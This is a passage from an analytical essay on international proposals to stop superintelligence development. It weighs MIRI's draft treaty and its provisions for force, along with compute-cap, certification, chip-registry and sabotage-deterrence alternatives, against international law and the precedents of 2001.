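*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest proposal. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty would stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. The researchers concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

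The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform, and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. The ban would cover training runs for ordinary commercial models such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models.

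Governments that sign must refrain from training above the agreed limits and must also prohibit and prevent it "within their borders and jurisdictions." If they discover a run above the limits, they must report and halt it. If a company in a member state trains too large a model, the other members therefore need not attribute the training to the government, only show that the government broke its own promise.

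It is unclear how strict the promise is. "Prevent" could mean that any secret run puts the host in breach, even if it had inspected every data center in the country. Elsewhere the draft has members agree not to "permit" such training, which is milder, since a government can hardly permit training it doesn't know about. A host that would be in breach however carefully it inspected has less reason to look for secret runs and report them. The jurists' standard of the 1920s, that a state must take all reasonable measures, would fit better.

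Under Article II, training that breaks the limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If the treaty required proof of danger, that proof might come only once the dangerous model existed. A fixed numerical limit also lets a company know whether it is complying.

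Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. They wanted a margin because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so after three years 10²⁴ FLOP could do what now takes about 27 times as much. The margin is sensible for a domestic rule with fines, but in this draft it lets other states assume the worst possible aim behind a run that Scher and colleagues think is probably harmless, and under Article XII that aim can justify an attack.

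### What non-members would lose

Countries that stay out of the agreement would face trade restrictions immediately, whether or not anyone there trains AI. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make those chips. Members would need authorization from the agreement's technical body to sell them other advanced chips, including many used in phones and cars. A company in a non-member country could still rent monitored computers in a member state, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too.

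The penalty falls on the state, and also on hospitals and carmakers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The paper presents it as an incentive to join, and compares it to the rule that countries without nuclear weapons may have nuclear materials only if they accept inspections. That seems fair up to a point, since a country that refuses inspectors can hardly demand the chips. But a country that joined would be bound by any treaty amendment the members of the Executive Council agreed on, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Armitage offered Pakistan a similar choice in 2001 and gave it less time to decide.

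Leaving the agreement would be harder than never joining. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its program.

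### Force against "a State or other actor"

Article XII would apply to both members and non-members. A member could take the draft's Protective Actions against "a State or other actor" if it had credible evidence of work toward superintelligence that broke the main articles, or of a plan to begin such work imminently. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations." MIRI's *Summary* notes that members would have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would have to help those that did, or at least not obstruct them.

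Because Article XII includes the words "or other actor," the evidence could concern a company alone, and the host government need not have known about the training or approved it. Bush claimed that the host shared the group's guilt. Article XII does not depend on the host's guilt, but it could still lead to missile strikes on the host's territory. It is closer to the "unwilling or unable" test, except that the acting state does not have to show that the host was either.

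In a hypothetical case, the United States, China and most other countries have joined the agreement, but state A, a middle-sized country without nuclear weapons, has not. A private firm in A owns 2,000 H100 chips that it bought before the agreement, and it starts training a translation model that will need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the run passes the limit after about six days and finishes in 29. State B, a member, learns of the run.

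| Step | What B could do to A under the draft | What happened to the Taliban |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Ask the Executive Council to request information; no fixed time to answer | Private warnings from 1998; public demands on September 20, 2001, to act "immediately" |
| Sanctions | Restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas | UN sanctions from late 1999 |
| Security Council | Appeal for action, then go on without it if necessary | The Council recognized a right of self-defense but did not expressly authorize the war |
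| Force | Sabotage, seize or destroy the firm's chips | Bombing of al-Qaeda and of the Taliban's own forces, from October 7 |
| The host's rulers | No regime change, annexation or permanent occupation | Overthrown within about two months; foreign troops stayed for twenty years |
| The end | Published conditions for stopping | Bush's demands, which the Taliban could not show they had fully met |

The warning is the weakest step. If A were a member, it would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and the Council could order an inspection with access within 24 hours. A non-member has no such timetable, so it has less protection than a member that broke the treaty, even though a treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it. Giving non-members the same five days would take up less than a fifth of this 29-day run.

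Sanctions and the Security Council are unlikely to work in the time available. The Taliban lived with sanctions for almost two years without giving up bin Laden. B could reasonably call a 29-day run time-sensitive and go straight to sabotage, so the gentler steps in the draft would rarely restrain anyone facing a real run. If B instead took the steps in order, it would arrive after the firm had finished the model, which the firm could copy onto a few drives and move. Destroying the chips would not destroy the copies, and the draft's conditions for stopping mention activities, chips and the end of the threat but not finished models. Scher and colleagues admit that controlling the use of a dangerous model would take much more intrusive measures than preventing its training.

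B would also have to find the firm. According to the proposal, intelligence services could probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could locate one with 1,000. A has 2,000 in one place and has declared nothing. The most likely source of information is an employee, and the draft would have members offer whistleblowers asylum. An employee can be mistaken or have a grudge, and B decides for itself what counts as credible. The presumption makes A's position worse. Proving that the model only translates would not help the firm, because the model's purpose is already assumed. The firm would have to show that the run was smaller than B thought.

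B has to guess both the effects of a strike and the danger of the run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike would certainly stop the run but would kill 20 people and carry a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 50,000. The expected number of deaths is 520. If the feared disaster would kill ten million people, the strike saves lives on average only when the chance that this run leads to it is above about 1 in 19,000. Of the two governments imagined earlier, the one that put the danger at 1 in 1,000 would find that striking saves lives, while the one that put it at 1 in a million would not. Experts cannot say with any confidence whether the danger from a translation model is above or below 1 in 19,000. The duty to act proportionately is supposed to protect A, but almost any action looks proportionate once everyone has to assume that the firm is trying to build something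 that could kill humanity.

The firm would lose chips worth about $60 million at the paper's prices. The sanctions would hurt exporters and travelers from A, the host state, and A's government would have to explain to its public why a foreign power had bombed a building in its territory.

The limits on force are the best part of the article and improve on 2001. Article XII would bar B from using the run as a reason to overthrow A's government or annex land. B would have to publish the purpose of the action, the assets it was targeting and the conditions under which it would stop. A's rulers would therefore know that they could stay in office if they gave up the chips. Schelling thought a threat needed this assurance, and Bush never gave it to the Taliban. But the article bans only permanent occupation, so B's troops could stay for some time. The action would end when B decided the threat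 had passed, and nobody could make B decide that.

### Whether self-defense covers a training run

Article XII opens by invoking the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require acting before superintelligence exists.

The legal case is weakest on Article 51's requirement of an armed attack, because a firm that trains a translation model is not attacking anyone. Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an attack lands, but the traditional test is strict. It comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, in a dispute with Britain over the burning of the *Caroline*, and requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." There is also no attacker in the usual sense. The main fear behind the proposals is that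 a company will lose control of its own system, which would be an accident, however terrible.

A defender would reply that Webster was thinking of armies and raiding parties, whose approach a government can see. If nobody could stop a finished superintelligence, the last chance to act would come during its training. This argument holds if its premise is true, but courts and most governments have not accepted the argument, partly because the state making it also supplies the premise.

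Consent and Security Council authorization are better legal grounds for using force. A state can consent to the use of force on its own territory, and members would arguably do so by signing the agreement. The African Union's founding treaty already lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide or war crimes. For non-members, the Security Council can authorize force against a threat to peace. An agreement led by the United States and China would start with the support of two of the five permanent members, and Russia, Britain and France would only have to refrain from a veto. The draft lets states act alone after trying the Council. Its legal basis would be stronger if it required the Council's approval for strikes on non-members, though any permanent member could then veto a strike to protect a friendly state.

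### Who judges the state that strikes

The Executive Council would review every Protective Action. If it found one unnecessary or disproportionate, it could call for sanctions against the state responsible. But its decisions generally need the agreement of all its members, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Either could also veto an inspection on its own soil. An earlier version, Article XII on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had the Council report its reviews to a conference of all the parties. The November draft dropped this provision. An ordinary member would have little protection against a false accusation by the United States or China, and a non-member would have even less.

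The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not ease the concern that enforcement could be a pretext for other aims. One is the American bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors. Weeks earlier, a new American law had made it policy to support removing Saddam Hussein, and the United States invaded in 2003. Another is the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which was followed by a larger war in 2026. Scher and colleagues claim only that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they work. These two also suggest that a limited strike may not stay limited. However, no treaty provision like Article XII bound the attackers in those cases, and a published promise to stop would at least give allies and voters a commitment to hold them to.

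The proposal also risks escalation. Members would agree not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but A, which has agreed to nothing, could call the strike an armed attack and ask an ally for help. The best defense of the proposal is that the threat would seldom have to be carried out. If Washington and Beijing both supported it, few allies would fight for a translation company, just as nobody came to the Taliban's aid. That defense works for a state like A, but not for a nuclear-armed host, including the two leading members, because carrying out the threat would do more harm than it prevented. For example, if an American company broke the limit and Washington ignored it, Article XII would entitle Malaysia to bomb a site in Virginia, but Malaysia could not credibly threaten to do so.

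### Treaties and trade penalties without force

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti of the AI company Conjecture, is an older draft that does not provide for the use of force. It would ban civilian and military systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold as MIRI's. Unlike MIRI's draft, it would also have banned using and possessing such systems, which would have outlawed GPT-4 when it was already on sale. Governments would regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP, declare their large stocks of chips and report suspected violations to the Security Council.

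Under this draft, the company faces whatever penalties its own government sets. A host that does nothing can be reported to the Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any response, and must settle disputes by peaceful means. Miotti left enforcement largely to an international agency that governments would negotiate later. The draft is therefore weak against a host that refuses to act. It does more for a host that is willing but unprepared, because each government would have to write and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model. Few governments could do either today without practice, and Pearlman and Atzili's work suggests that threats don't work on a host that lacks the means to comply.

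Trager et al. (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. Certification would depend on whether a country had adequate rules for civilian AI and enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified ones. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, adds a possible ban on exporting specialized chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. It suggests that a few major players could start the system and draw others in.

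*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on possible global bodies for AI, points out that some organizations already monitor whole countries in this way. These organizations include the Financial Action Task Force and the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping.

American aviation rules are an example of this. The Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign governments' safety oversight. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and until it restored the rating in September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, however well they maintained their planes. The airlines had done nothing wrong, but they had reason to press their government to fix the problem. Under Trager's proposal, the host state's exporters would be in the same position, even if the AI company sold nothing abroad and lost nothing directly.

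This proposal applies Byman's graded pressure on tolerant hosts, with a published standard and no need to prove that the host knew of any particular training run. It avoids the worst problems of Article XII, since a country mistakenly refused a certificate loses money but can reapply. But as AI spreads through design offices and factories, almost every product will have some AI in its supply chain, so the import ban would either become a general embargo or depend on declarations that customs officers cannot check. An uncertified country could also complain to the World Trade Organization, though its rules allow exceptions for security and for protecting life. Import bans also work slowly, so they suit a country with lax laws better than one where a dangerous run will finish in a month.

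A narrower trade measure, the Secure Chips Agreement, would cover only chips. Belfield proposes it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes him as calling it a non-proliferation treaty for state-of-the-art AI chips. It would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique ID and recording it in a registry. With a registry, B in the invented case could have known about the 2,000 chips before anyone used them. As with MIRI's chip rules, the burden of staying out would fall on the whole country, though chips already there would keep working until they wore out.

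### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, doubted that great powers would keep a treaty. They argued that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would ban, that each side would suspect the other of secret work, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

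*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states racing toward superintelligence already face a threat of sabotage. Such a state would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would sabotage the project first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It describes an escalation from spying to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI, though it considers missile strikes probably unnecessary. For terrorists and small pariah states, whose behavior is harder to predict, the paper would rely on denying them chips.

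This reverses the pattern of 2001, when the United States used force against a weak host and diplomacy with strong ones, since sabotage here is aimed mainly at great powers. The distinction between company and state nearly disappears, because a rival would treat a private firm's training run as part of its country's bid for dominance. The company would be harmed first, through ruined training runs and broken equipment, and the state would suffer if the conflict escalated.

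The scheme depends on rivals being able to see each other's AI projects. Nuclear deterrence responds to an attack that nobody could miss, but here a state must judge a project inside another state's buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. That is a looser trigger than MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company could not know in advance whether it had crossed it. A nervous or badly informed government might attack a data center that was only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee this and want rivals to build data centers far from cities and open them to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying.

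Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so wrecking a run might delay them by only days. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert methods partly because training is unpredictable enough to hide them, but a company that blames a faulty chip will start again, and its government will not know that anyone has threatened it. Repeated sabotage would push companies to hide or fortify their work. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give rivals time to interfere. They also propose an understanding, modeled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, that neither side will bury its data centers. The strategy is meant to work without lengthy treaty negotiations, but it would still need at least informal agreements and some inspection.

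With inspections backed by sabotage, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues starts to resemble MIRI's draft. The MIRI draft includes a numerical limit, a public statement for each attack and written conditions for stopping, while Hendrycks and colleagues would leave more of this to each government's judgment. Either proposal would be safer if rivals could ask about a suspicious project before attacking it. MIRI's staged plan has Washington and Beijing set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs well before they agree on any limits. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it is not known to cover notice of training runs.
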